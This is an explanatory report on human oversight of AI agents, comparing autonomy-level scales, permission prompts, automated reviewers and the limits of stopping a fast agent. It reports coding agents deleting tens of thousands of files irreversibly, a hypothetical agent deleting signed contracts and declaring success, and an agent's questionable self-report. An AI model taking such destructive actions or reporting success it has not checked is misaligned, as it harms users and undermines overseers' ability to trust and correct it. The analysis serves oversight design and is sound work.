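# Taking humans out of the loop of AI agents: autonomy levels, speed of action and the limits of intervention

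## What does it mean to have a person in the loop of an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or changing files. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers questions, an agent can carry out a task of many steps on somebody's behalf. An agent has a "human in the loop" when it cannot take certain actions until a person approves them. Policymakers and developers treat these approvals as a standard protection against an agent's mistakes, but many users are switching them off.

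### The agent's cycle of action

An AI agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot delete a file by itself. A second program, which engineers call the harness, gives it the user's request and a list of tools, and carries out the actions it selects. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the sequence for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the request to the model, which returns either a final message to the user or a tool call, meaning one action through a tool, such as a single command. The harness executes any tool call, adds the result to the text the model has received so far, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message instead of a tool call, and control then returns to the user. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before that happens. The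 basic cycle does not require a person to be involved in any of them.

Ordinary software also acts without a person. A company might run a script every night that deletes files older than two years. But somebody wrote that rule, and anybody could read it before the first run. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines an agent as a system that decides for itself how to achieve what the user wants instead of following a fixed script. An agent given the job of clearing out old files would therefore work out its rule for what to delete during the run.

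Suppose an office manager asks an agent to free up space on a company server by clearing out old files. The run might go like this:

1. The agent lists the server's folders with their sizes. Three folders take up most of the disk.
2. It searches those three for files that nobody has changed in two years, and gets back about 4,000 names.
3. It opens a handful of the files. They look like outdated reports and duplicate exports.
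4. It moves all 4,000 files into a temporary folder.
5. It deletes the temporary folder.
6. It measures the free space, finds that the disk is now half empty, and writes a message saying that the job is done.

Listing, searching and opening change nothing on the server. Someone could reverse the move, but if the company keeps no backup, the deletion is an irreversible action, meaning nobody can undo its effect.

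Suppose forty of the files are signed contracts the company must keep for ten years. A search by date doesn't distinguish a contract that nobody has edited since the signing from a forgotten export, and the agent happened to open none of the contracts. Its closing message reports success, which is true by the measure it used. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call this kind of cycle "easy to draw and hard to validate". They want any check on an agent's work to compare the actual state of the system with the user's objective and the applicable constraints, because the model's own belief that it succeeded is poor evidence.

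### Where a person can step in

A person can intervene most easily before the run starts. The manager could write "leave the contracts alone" into the request, but people often don't think of such things in advance. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, notes that users' descriptions of their preferences are almost always unclear or incomplete. In its example, a user asks an agent for the ingredients of a Japanese cheesecake and discovers, too late for a refund, that the agent has bought a plane ticket to Japan.

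The manager could also ask for a plan. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode in which it lists its intended steps, and the user edits or approves the whole plan before the agent carries it out. For the server, the plan might be to find files unchanged for two years, move them, and then delete them. Someone who knows that the contracts are old could object to that rule, even though the agent has not yet run its search and the plan contains no file names. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to allow a single action. This suggests that they engage with plans, but it is weaker evidence of careful reading than it looks, because a plan contains far more to disagree with than a routine command does.

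A permission prompt is a request to allow a single action. Users of Anthropic's apps can set each kind of action to run freely, wait for approval or stay blocked, so an agent may be free to read a calendar but need approval to send an invitation. On the server, a sensible setting would let the agent list and search freely but require approval before it deletes anything. Shavit and colleagues regard approval as the standard safeguard for decisions too important to delegate even at a small risk of error. They think the hard part is giving the user enough context to understand what the approval will do. For example, the prompt "Delete the temporary folder?" is accurate but gives the manager no information about the contracts.

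Once the run is under way, the manager can watch the tool calls and interrupt. Anthropic describes the user of Claude Code as free to "watch, redirect, or step away". The manager can still save everything by stopping the run between the move and the deletion, but after the deletion it is too late for a stop to save anything. Watching gets harder when an agent hands parts of the job to other agents working in parallel, because there is no longer a single sequence of actions to follow. Shavit and colleagues suggest a stop that doesn't depend on anyone watching, in which the agent times out at intervals until a person reviews the run and reauthorises it.

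The agent can also involve the person by asking a question. Anthropic reports that users interrupt Claude only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, while Claude checks in roughly twice as often. So a good part of the human involvement in hard tasks depends on the model detecting its own uncertainty, and in the server example it has no particular reason to be uncertain.

The last option is for a person to review a log of the agent's actions after the fact. A log covers every action without slowing the agent down, so it is far less burdensome than approval. Shavit and colleagues say that actions subject only to later review should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. The manager can use the log to identify the forty lost files, but can restore them only if the company has a backup.

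### In, on and out of the loop

Three terms sort these arrangements, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

With a *human in the loop*, an agent moves a manager's files, asks for permission to delete them, and waits. If the manager is at lunch, the files are not deleted. With a *human on the loop*, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, so the deletion goes ahead if the manager is at lunch. With a *human out of the loop*, nobody approves or watches the actions while they happen. The manager starts the job in the evening and reads the closing message the next morning. The manager still influences the run by choosing the goal, and perhaps the tools, and can read the log.

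In a single run, an agent might list files freely (human out of the loop), move them while a person watches (on the loop) and delete them only with a person's approval (in the loop). The terms therefore describe individual actions better than whole products. There are also finer scales, such as the five user roles that Kevin Feng and colleagues proposed in 2025.

The terms also describe how a system is set up, which may differ from what the person in front of it is doing. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report on autonomous weapons, counted some weapons with a human on the loop as "fully autonomous" because supervision could be so limited that they were effectively out-of-the-loop weapons. An office manager who has the agent's window open behind a spreadsheet is effectively out of the loop too. Approvals can also become a formality through approval fatigue, the decline in attention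 of people who are asked to approve many actions. Zhu and Cai warn against treating the existence of a takeover button as proof of effective control, and that seems right for permission prompts as well.

### Three traditions behind the phrase

Confusion about what the person is for comes partly from history. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the idea of a person in the loop to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, and the person is expected to do something different in each field.

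In aviation, the pilot's role is to prevent harm by monitoring the automation that flies the aircraft and taking over when it fails. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described the classic difficulty with this arrangement, which she called an irony of automation. The more the automated system does, the more the operator's skill and grasp of the situation fade, so the operator is least prepared when they must take over.

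In the debate on weapons, the role of a person in the loop is to authorise the use of force. Human Rights Watch defined an in-the-loop weapon as one that selects targets and delivers force only on a human command, and an on-the-loop weapon as one whose operator can override it. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, "in the loop" roughly matches the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" its operator-supervised one. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* classes "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous because a person has selected the target, even though the missile then relies on autonomous functions to reach it. By that standard, a manager who approves an AI agent's plan and then stops watching is still in the loop. US policy doesn't always require a human in the loop. It calls for "appropriate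 levels" of human judgment, and War on the Rocks lists as a myth the belief that the Defense Department's directive requires a human in the loop whenever forces use weapons at the tactical level.

In machine learning, the person in the loop is a teacher who labels data, rates outputs and corrects mistakes, and developers use those judgments to train the next version of the system. A user's approval of an agent's plan can also become training data. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, developers count the approvals as success, and training then favours agents whose plans are easy to skim. They infer this risk from how developers train and evaluate agents, and do not report a measured case.

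The user of an AI agent takes on all three jobs, usually without the training that a pilot or a weapons operator gets, and in addition to the work that led them to use the agent. Mitchell and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to this double role of user and overseer. The office manager, for example, wanted a clean server and was not hired to supervise a machine.

### Which kind of agency removes the person

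It is tempting to think that an agent pushes people out simply by becoming more capable. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, give a more useful breakdown. They decline to draw a line between agents and other software, and list four properties that increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal without anyone spelling out how. The manager said "old files" and left the agent to decide what counts as old.
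- Directness of impact: how far the system's actions affect the world with no human mediating or intervening. The agent deletes the files itself, where a less direct system would hand the manager a list.
- Goal-directedness: how far the system acts as if someone had built it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective, here free disk space.
- Long-term planning: how far its decisions depend on one another over time in pursuit of a goal. The move into a temporary folder makes sense only as preparation for the deletion.

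Of the four characteristics of agency that Chan and colleagues describe, only directness of impact, which they explain as acting "without a human in the loop", excludes the person by definition. An agent can score high on the other three and still wait for approval before every deletion. Conversely, many factory robots run for long periods with no operator, but they are not agents under Chan and colleagues' definition because they work strictly within the factory and affect only the product they are making. Removing the person is therefore a separate design decision from building a more capable agent.

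But the other properties make the person's job harder. Because of underspecification, whoever approves the deletion is judging a rule they did not write. With long-term planning, a single tool call may look harmless when seen alone. The same feature that makes an agent convenient can also take away control. Chan and colleagues give the example of a system that compiles a literature review from a topic alone. Its user would no longer need to specify which papers are relevant, but would also lose the ability to do so.

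### Why people leave the loop

The case for removing the person starts with the time that oversight takes. If the manager has to inspect all 4,000 files, the agent has saved very little work. Chan and colleagues expect companies that deploy more agentic systems to earn more than their competitors, because a system that needs less intervention costs less to run, and a system free to choose its own method may find an approach that no person would have thought of. Shavit and colleagues add that a radiologist could have time for many more patients if an agent compiled reports and asked patients basic follow-up questions without supervision.

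Programmers' main complaint about approving an agent's actions is the interruptions. Claude Code originally asked for approval of every file write and shell command by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* concedes that this was safe but meant that users could not start a large task and walk away. Some developers turned the checks off altogether. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its non-enterprise plans. In this mode an automated reviewer, itself a model, allows or blocks each tool call in place of the user. Anthropic says that this suits runs lasting hours, and that among its business customers, users of the mode submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Those users had chosen the mode themselves, so some of the gap may reflect busier programmers, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure their quality. There is still demand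 for agents that work unattended. The robotics company Nuro, for example, leaves research agents running overnight and has engineers review the finished work in the morning. Anthropic also argues that the change improves safety, because the reviewer catches more dangerous commands than people do when they click through prompts all day.

Whether the office manager's presence would have saved the forty contracts depends on the manager's role, the time available and what the manager knows. A manager whom the agent must ask before deleting files can do things that someone who only watches cannot. Time matters because the agent may go from the move to the deletion in a second or two. The manager must also know enough to recognize contracts in a list of 4,000 file names.

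## How do autonomy levels for AI agents define human oversight?

An autonomy level is a step on a scale that ranks AI agents by how far their developers designed them to work without a user. Most of these scales have five or six levels, but the same number can mean different things on different scales. Some researchers ranked the user's role, while others ranked the structure of the program or the share of the work that the agent does alone. A company that reports a "level 4 agent" therefore tells an overseer very little unless it names the scale.

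### Older scales of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces the idea of graduated levels to them. At the bottom of the scale the person does everything. Over the next few levels the computer offers options, narrows them down and recommends one. At level 5, which corresponds to human in the loop, it carries out its recommendation if the person approves. At level 6, which corresponds to human on the loop, it gives the person a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without waiting for approval or a veto, and the levels differ mainly in whether it tells the person afterwards.

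A single scale like this assigns one level of automation to a whole job. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split the job into four functions, which *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) summarises as acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it. A designer can choose a different level of automation for each function. An agent on the office manager's server could search the folders without supervision but leave every deletion to the manager.

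The most familiar autonomy scale is the Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5. According to the summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), the driver of a level 2 car must stay engaged while the car handles some functions. A level 3 car does all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. At level 4, the driver does not need to intervene as long as the conditions hold.

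Jim Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, argues in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2026) that the car levels gave regulators, manufacturers, insurers and buyers a shared vocabulary, and he wants similar levels for agents. Porter and colleagues are more critical of the car levels. They point out that carmakers now use terms such as "Level 2+" because the definition of level 3 leaves them uncertain about regulation. They also point out that a level 3 car has a human as its fallback, while a level 3 ship, on one maritime scale, does not.

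### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides the scale that other work on agents borrows most often. It leaves out driving conditions and defines each level only by the user's role. To isolate that role, Feng, McDonald and Zhang keep the model, the tools and the computer fixed and take a single request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, through all five levels. The office manager's request to free up space on the server can be taken through the same levels, and because it ends in an irreversible deletion, it shows more clearly what the user can still prevent in each role.

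At level 1 the user is an *operator*. The user plans the work, and the agent acts only on command or proposes an action and waits. The manager would ask which folders are largest, pick one, ask for the files that nobody has edited in two years, read the names and tell the agent which to delete. The manager can change anything at any time, because the agent has no plan of its own. The agent also leaves questions of preference to the user, such as what counts as "old". Feng and colleagues put Microsoft Copilot at this level, and think it suits high-stakes expert work and people who are trying to learn a skill. The safety of the forty contracts depends on how carefully the manager checks, and the manager saves little time.

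At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*, and the user and agent both plan and act. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it and takes on some of the steps. The manager might take the legal department's folder and leave the duplicate exports to the agent. They work in parallel with a shared view of progress, and the manager can change the agent's work directly or take it over at any point. This level requires more back-and-forth than any other. The contracts survive if they fall in the manager's share of the work, or if the manager spots the flaw in the two-year rule while editing the plan.

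The level 3 user is a *consultant*. The agent does most of the planning and nearly all of the work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences. The user can comment, pause the run and request changes, but may have no way to edit the agent's output or take control. On the server, the agent might present its plan and ask whether the company must keep any types of records. That question would save the contracts, but only if the agent asks it, and Feng and colleagues list the timing of such questions as an open problem. Their examples of level 3 agents include Google's Gemini Deep Research and GitHub's coding agent.

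At level 4 the user is an *approver*. The agent shows its plan but doesn't invite comments on it. It involves the user only when it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires approval, and the user can specify some of those actions beforehand. In the research example, a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, whereas a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to approve it. Similarly, the manager is no longer asked an open question about records, only "Delete the temporary folder?" The manager can still prevent the deletion by answering "no", but only if the agent classed it as consequential and therefore asked. Feng and colleagues note that it may be hard to determine reliably which actions are consequential, and they leave the question open.

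At level 5 the user is an *observer*. The agent plans, acts and overcomes obstacles by itself, and the user can't correct or redirect it, only read its activity log or stop it with an emergency off-switch. If the manager sees a contract's name in the log after the move, the only remedy is to shut down the whole run, which leaves 4,000 files in a temporary folder for somebody to sort. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for material so complex that a user's involvement would make the result worse, and for agents confined to a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what their actions can affect.

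These roles don't correspond exactly to the three loop terms. A level 5 observer may watch the agent, ready to switch it off, which puts a human on the loop, or may only read the log the next morning, which leaves the human out of it. Frameworks that adopt the scale also define level 5 differently. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* says the level 5 user can only monitor, and doesn't mention an off switch. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, adapt the scale for public authorities and describe a level 5 human who "monitors and can intervene". A public official who knew only that an agent was level 5 would not know whether they could intervene.

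The scale also does not necessarily measure human oversight, because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which can be another AI agent. This definition makes sense for systems in which one agent hands work to others. But it means that an agent can qualify for level 4 by asking another agent for approval before every consequential action, even if no person approves any of them.

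### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues base the five roles on the argument that an agent's autonomy doesn't simply increase as models improve. They separate three properties that people often confuse. Capability is how well an agent performs on tests. Agency is its capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends heavily on its tools. Autonomy is how far its developers designed it to operate without the user.

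Agency, autonomy and capability can vary independently. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency but high autonomy if it runs all day in the background unsupervised. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before each step, or let a mediocre one handle simple tasks alone.

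By contrast, an influential scale by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind links higher autonomy to progress in capability, according to *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents. Higher levels do require capability, since nobody can sensibly offer a level 5 agent that fails at most of its tasks. But a capable agent doesn't have to operate at a high level, since the same coding agent can run with or without permission prompts.

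Safin and Balta raise a subtler objection. They keep autonomy and agency as separate axes but argue that in practice a designer can't set one without considering the other. With higher autonomy, people have fewer chances to correct errors, so the agent is reliable only if its tools are restricted to what the model can handle unaided. Their argument is qualitative and doesn't formalize the relationship between the two. It is still a useful correction to the idea that autonomy and agency can be set independently, because some of the combinations a developer is free to choose are bad.

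### Testing for a level

If autonomy is separate from capability, an ordinary benchmark score can't reveal it. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" instead, in which the agent attempts test tasks with a user on standby. The aim is to find the least user involvement at which the agent reaches a set threshold of success, which they call *T*. It works like this:

1. The agent attempts the tasks with no help. If it reaches *T*, it is a level 5 agent.
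2. If it falls short, the user begins to approve and reject actions, as a level 4 user would, and the agent tries again.
3. If that isn't enough, the user adds the kind of advice that belongs to level 3, and so on down the scale.
4. The user keeps a record of the help given. The involvement recorded when the agent first reaches *T* determines its level.

Since a level 1 rating takes five rounds, testers can save money by starting at the level they expect and moving up or down. The standby user can be a person or another AI.

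Let *s*(ℓ) be the agent's success rate when the user helps as a level ℓ user would. The agent's level is the highest ℓ for which *s*(ℓ) ≥ *T*, the threshold. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of tasks alone, 75% with approvals and 85% with advice. It is level 3 if *T* is 80%, level 4 if *T* is 70% and level 5 if *T* is 60%. A level from this test therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the threshold and the set of tasks.

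The harder problem is that the test seems to measure an agent's capability as well as its design. If a developer has built in a hard stop before every deletion, an unassisted agent will stall there and fail, and the result will correctly reflect the design. But a weak agent that its developer has set to run unattended will also fail alone. If it does better with advice, the test will place it at level 3, even though nobody advises it in actual use. An agent that is both unreliable and unsupervised should not receive such a reassuringly low rating.

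The threshold also measures success at the task but does not count damage done along the way. If the task is "free up half the disk", the server agent passes without help even if it deletes forty contracts. Feng and colleagues present the procedure as an early sketch and report no trial of it. For overseers to rely on it, the procedure would need to count harmful side effects as failures and test the agent with the permissions it will have in use.

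### Scales that measure something else

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents on five levels by how much of the program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between two paths that a developer wrote. At the third, it picks a function, such as a file search, and the inputs for it. At the fourth, it also decides whether to continue and what to do next, which is the cycle described in the previous section. At the fifth, which the paper calls fully autonomous, the model writes new code and runs it.

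The user doesn't appear in these definitions, so a permission prompt makes no difference to the level. But the scale captures something that the five roles miss. Suppose the server agent has functions for listing, searching and moving files, but none for deleting them. It can't delete the contracts, whatever its user does. If it can write and run its own scripts, leaving out the delete function no longer protects them, because a script can delete files too. At the top level, therefore, an overseer has no complete list of possible actions to review in advance. The definition of that level is ambiguous, though. The paper's table requires only that the model creates and executes code, while the text refers to code "beyond predefined constraints", which might exclude an agent confined to a sandbox.

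Kasirzadeh and Gabriel modeled their autonomy levels on those for self-driving cars, ranking agents by the share of tasks they do alone. An A.0 system depends entirely on the person it works for. An A.1 system handles one automated task, and an A.2 system handles a range of them with a person ready to take over. An A.3 system does most tasks independently but needs input for "critical determinations". An A.4 system does all tasks alone in certain circumstances, and an A.5 system does them all without oversight.

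A share is a flawed measure because it depends on what counts as one task and treats all tasks alike. The office manager's job had six steps. An agent that performs five of them unsupervised and asks about the deletion does 83% of the steps alone. So does an agent that deletes without asking and asks only whether it may measure the free space afterwards. The phrase "critical determinations" partly solves this problem, since the deletion is plainly one, but then the level of autonomy depends on the kind of step rather than the share.

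Lassiter and Bent compare this scale with the DeepMind scale by Morris and colleagues and the five user roles by Feng and colleagues. The latter two apply the same terms to different parties. Morris and colleagues call the *AI* a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3, while Feng and colleagues call the *user* a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3. A "consultant" agent could therefore be one that waits for a person to call on it, or one that runs the project and occasionally calls on a person.

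Translating levels from one scale to another is also risky. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, included only agents with at least "intermediate" autonomy (A.3), which it equated with level 2 of the user roles. But an A.3 agent does most of the work and needs a person only for critical decisions, which sounds more like level 3 or 4. The definitions make the index's match hard to defend, even though Feng co-wrote the index.

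Instead of giving a system a single number, Porter and colleagues' INSYTE framework scores it from 0 to 5 on each of eight axes and plots the scores on a radar chart. Two axes cover how developers specified the system and how well it adapts to change, two cover the breadth and depth of its tasks, and two cover the variety and pace of change in its surroundings. The last two, which are the most relevant here, measure independence from intervention and independence from oversight separately. A system may need hardly any intervention and still require constant monitoring, for example because a law demands it. An overnight run on the server scores 5 for intervention, since nobody steps in, and 3 for oversight, since the manager assesses the result at the end. If the manager watches throughout, the oversight score drops to 0 but the intervention score stays at 5, a distinction the observer role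 does not make.

The framework's drawback is its complexity, since six possible scores on each of eight axes give 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, patterns. Sixteen researchers and practitioners tried it in two rounds, and the authors clarified the level descriptions in response to the first. That is reasonable evidence that specialists can use the framework, but it is hard to see how a rule for users could start from a radar chart.

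A fourth approach is to read the agent's code without running it. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) did this for ten applications built on AutoGen, an open-source agent framework. They scored autonomy as low, middle or high on two aspects of impact (what actions the system can take, and in what environment) and three of oversight (how the developer arranged the agents' interactions, whether the agents consult a human, and what a user can observe). They judged human involvement from a single setting, which can be "always", "terminate" or "never".

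Seven of the ten applications never consult the user, so they received the high score for human involvement. Another, GPT-Academic, consults its user at every step but can run arbitrary code with access to the internet and its host machine. Averaging the scores across the five aspects would hide that combination.

Three researchers did the scoring, and their agreement was good overall, at 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more agreement than expected by chance. Agreement was about the same on human involvement (0.65) but only 0.30 on what actions the agent could take, partly because developers can add tools of their own that are hard to classify.

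Reading an agent's code takes little effort and avoids the risk of a test running out of control. It also shows how much oversight depends on defaults, since developers mostly kept the settings that came with AutoGen. But the code may suggest more human oversight than a system has. An agent on the "always" setting can continue by itself after a delay if its developer has enabled an automatic reply, so a person who is away when the agent asks for input goes from being in the loop to being on the loop. Some systems also have one agent that talks to the user while others work with no human input, so a human role in the code is weak evidence that a person oversees the work. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check but object that it can't capture how user and agent interact.

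### One coding agent on four scales

Claude Code, the coding agent from the previous section, shows how far the scales diverge, both with its original permission prompts and in auto mode, where an automated reviewer stands in for the user. Reavis's proposal is the natural fourth scale here, since it ranks agents by what a person approves. At level 1 a person approves every action, at level 2 a whole plan, and at level 3 only actions outside set boundaries. At level 4 the person just monitors, and at level 5 the system sets its own goals. Applying the published definitions gives roughly these results:

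| Scale | What it ranks | Approval for every write and command | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues (1 to 5) | The user's role | 4, with some controls from lower levels | Between 4 and 5 |
| Mitchell and colleagues (five levels) | The model's control of the program | Top level | Top level |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (0 to 5) | Share of tasks done alone | 3 | 3 or 4 |
| Reavis (0 to 5) | What a person approves | 1 | 3 |

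When Claude Code asks for approval before every action, it ranks near the bottom of Reavis's scale and at the top of another. Reavis's own example of level 1 is a coding assistant that presents each proposed action for review. On the other scale, agents that write and run new code get the top rating, and Claude Code does this whether or not it asks first. On the user-role scale, Claude Code does not fit any single level. It does the planning, as at level 4, but approval before each action is a level 1 control, and the user's freedom to interrupt and redirect it belongs to level 3 or below. Auto mode removes most of the approvals and keeps that freedom, so it matches neither the approver nor the observer level.

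The scales also respond differently when someone turns the prompts off. The program's level rises by two on Reavis's scale but stays the same on the one by Mitchell and colleagues. A scale like Reavis's is better for an overseer who wants to know how much a person still checks, while one like Mitchell and colleagues' is better for judging what the program could do if the checking failed.

### What a level leaves out

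A level in the scheme by Feng and colleagues defines the overseer's role, but not how serious the agent's mistakes could be. Safin and Balta describe two systems that both run with little or no human involvement. One scans new legislation, writes briefings and posts them to an internal dashboard. The other carries out a whole procurement or contract filing and writes to official records at every step. A supervisor monitors both systems but approves none of their actions. If the first system misreads a law, the supervisor gets a wrong briefing, but if the second files the wrong contract, undoing it may take a formal cancellation or an appeal.

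Kasirzadeh and Gabriel encounter the same problem with real systems. They assign autonomy level A.3 to both AlphaGo, which plays a board game, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools that let it act on a computer. This is one reason they rate agents on efficacy, goal complexity and generality as well as autonomy.

The simple scale can be defended on the grounds that it was never meant to measure danger. Safin and Balta point out that the design of an agent's autonomy determines whether a human must approve an action, but whether anyone can undo the action depends on the action itself. They therefore keep the five roles and add five levels of agency. These run from a model that only reasons over the text it receives, through safe local tools and read-only access, to changes that are easy to reverse and finally changes that are hard to reverse. On the server, moving the files is at level four and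 deleting them without a backup is at level five. Rating both autonomy and agency distinguishes the legislation monitor from the filing agent.

Feng and colleagues would presumably welcome leaving tools and consequences out of the level, because they treat autonomy and agency as two things that can be adjusted separately to govern agents. If the level included tools and consequences, a developer could not hold those fixed and study the effect of changing only the user's role. A short scale is also easier to remember and to write into a policy, or into the certificates that Feng and colleagues want outside bodies to issue. Reavis wonders whether six levels are too many and three would be enough, but also insists that level 3 autonomy carries a very different risk over financial transactions than over easily reversed actions.

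This defence works for reversibility. It is less convincing for factors that change how much oversight the role provides, because a second scale for the agent's tools would not capture them. One such factor is the user's competence. Level 4 includes both approvers who can recognise a contract in a list of file names and approvers who can't, though only the former are a safeguard. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the intended users' competence would improve their assessment, but that information isn't in the code. Another factor is the number of agents per person. A manager responsible for twenty agents has the same role as a manager responsible for one, but perhaps a twentieth of the attention for each agent.

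Speed of action is also missing. In a footnote, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that a fuller version of their efficacy measure could include speed and reversibility. Porter and colleagues have an axis for how fast a system's surroundings change, but none for how fast the system itself acts. Yet the only control left at level 5 is an off-switch, and its usefulness depends on how fast the agent acts. The supervisor of the legislation monitor may have days to catch a faulty briefing before anyone relies on it, whereas the office manager has a second or two between the move and the deletion and will almost certainly press the off-switch too late.

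## Why can an agent do serious damage before anyone notices?

Switching off an agent protects only what it has not yet touched. How much remains untouched depends on how fast the agent acts, how many actions it takes during the run and how much it can reach. Developers reported several accidents in 2026 in which these factors combined, although the people involved mostly blamed the agents' reach, specifically loose permissions and poor backups.

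### Speed and intervention time

Intervention time, *T*, is the number of seconds a person needs to notice a problem, understand it and stop the agent. An agent that carries out *r* actions a second completes *r* × *T* actions before the stop takes effect. If the agent can reach only *N* files (or orders, or messages), the damage stops growing once all *N* are affected.

Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, reports a case from September 2026 in which a developer said that Claude Code had deleted about 48,000 files from a live project in 103 seconds. At that average rate of about 466 files a second, a user who took ten seconds to intervene would have lost about 4,660 files, and one who took a minute would have lost almost 28,000. After 103 seconds, stopping the agent would have saved none of the 48,000 files.

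Ten seconds is optimistic because it assumes that somebody is watching the screen when the deletion starts and that the screen shows something alarming. The agent did all of this with one script, and a script deleting the wrong files can look just like one deleting the right ones. This one did both, since the developer wanted about 7,300 of the deleted files gone. To recognise the problem, a user would have had to notice that the count was too high or that a path led to the wrong folder. They would then have had to stop the script itself, which may keep running after the agent has stopped.

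The rate *r* has to count effects, because counting tool calls makes an agent look slower than it is. An agent may take several seconds to choose each tool call, but if a call starts a program, the program runs at the computer's speed. A user who checked in after every tool call would have checked once before the 48,000 deletions and not again until they were finished.

Saving most of the files is also less useful than it sounds. Stopping the agent after ten seconds saves 90% of them, but a software project missing a tenth of its files probably won't run, and the user may not know which files are gone.

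A slow deletion can do as much damage as a fast one if nobody is watching. Saw_Moe's post on a Google developer forum, *Claude deleted my one week work!*, quotes an agent's message that a delete command had been running for more than 16 minutes and had removed all the source code of a web application. This is weak evidence, because the 16-minute figure comes from the agent, and the command may have done its damage in the first few seconds and then hung.

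### A precedent from automated trading

Trading firms faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In late July 2012 Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, updated the software on the servers that routed its orders, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held a disused function, which incoming orders reactivated when the market opened on 1 August. The old code no longer tracked which orders it had already filled, so it kept sending them.

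According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against Knight Capital, the firm's system made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $170,000 a second.

Knight's staff were professionals, at work, with their employer's survival at stake, and they still lost time at every stage. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that identified the fault, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Once the trouble was obvious, the engineers suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers that had it. This made matters worse, because those servers then started running the old function too. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its staff were diagnosing the fault while the system continued to trade.

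The router was a fixed program that could not improvise, and this team still took 45 minutes to stop it, even though their own firm had installed it. So it seems unlikely that an office manager with a spreadsheet open in front of the agent's window would intervene within ten seconds.

### Many actions, each with a small chance of harm

Calculations based on an agent's speed apply once something has gone wrong, and the chance of that rises with the number of actions the agent takes. Suppose each action has a probability *p* of being harmful, regardless of how the others turn out. The chance that none of *n* actions is harmful is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.8% and *n* = 100, that is about 55%.

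| Actions in the run | Chance of at least one harmful action if *p* = 0.1% | If *p* = 0.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 8% |
| 50 | 5% | 33% |
| 100 | 10% | 55% |
| 500 | 39% | 98% |

The 0.8% is only an illustration. It matches a published estimate of the share of agents' actions that are irreversible, but most irreversible actions, such as sending an email the user asked for, do no harm. At 0.8%, the risk passes 50% at the 87th action. To bring the risk for 100 actions down to 5%, a developer would have to reduce *p* to about 0.05%, or one action in 2,000. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user, so an error rate that would be excellent for a single command can still leave a high risk over a whole run.

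A good record on earlier tasks is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The developer who lost the 48,000 files had given the agent eleven related jobs, and the first ten went well, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). An agent that ruined one such job in ten on average would still complete ten in a row successfully about 35% of the time. Its user would probably check less carefully after each success.

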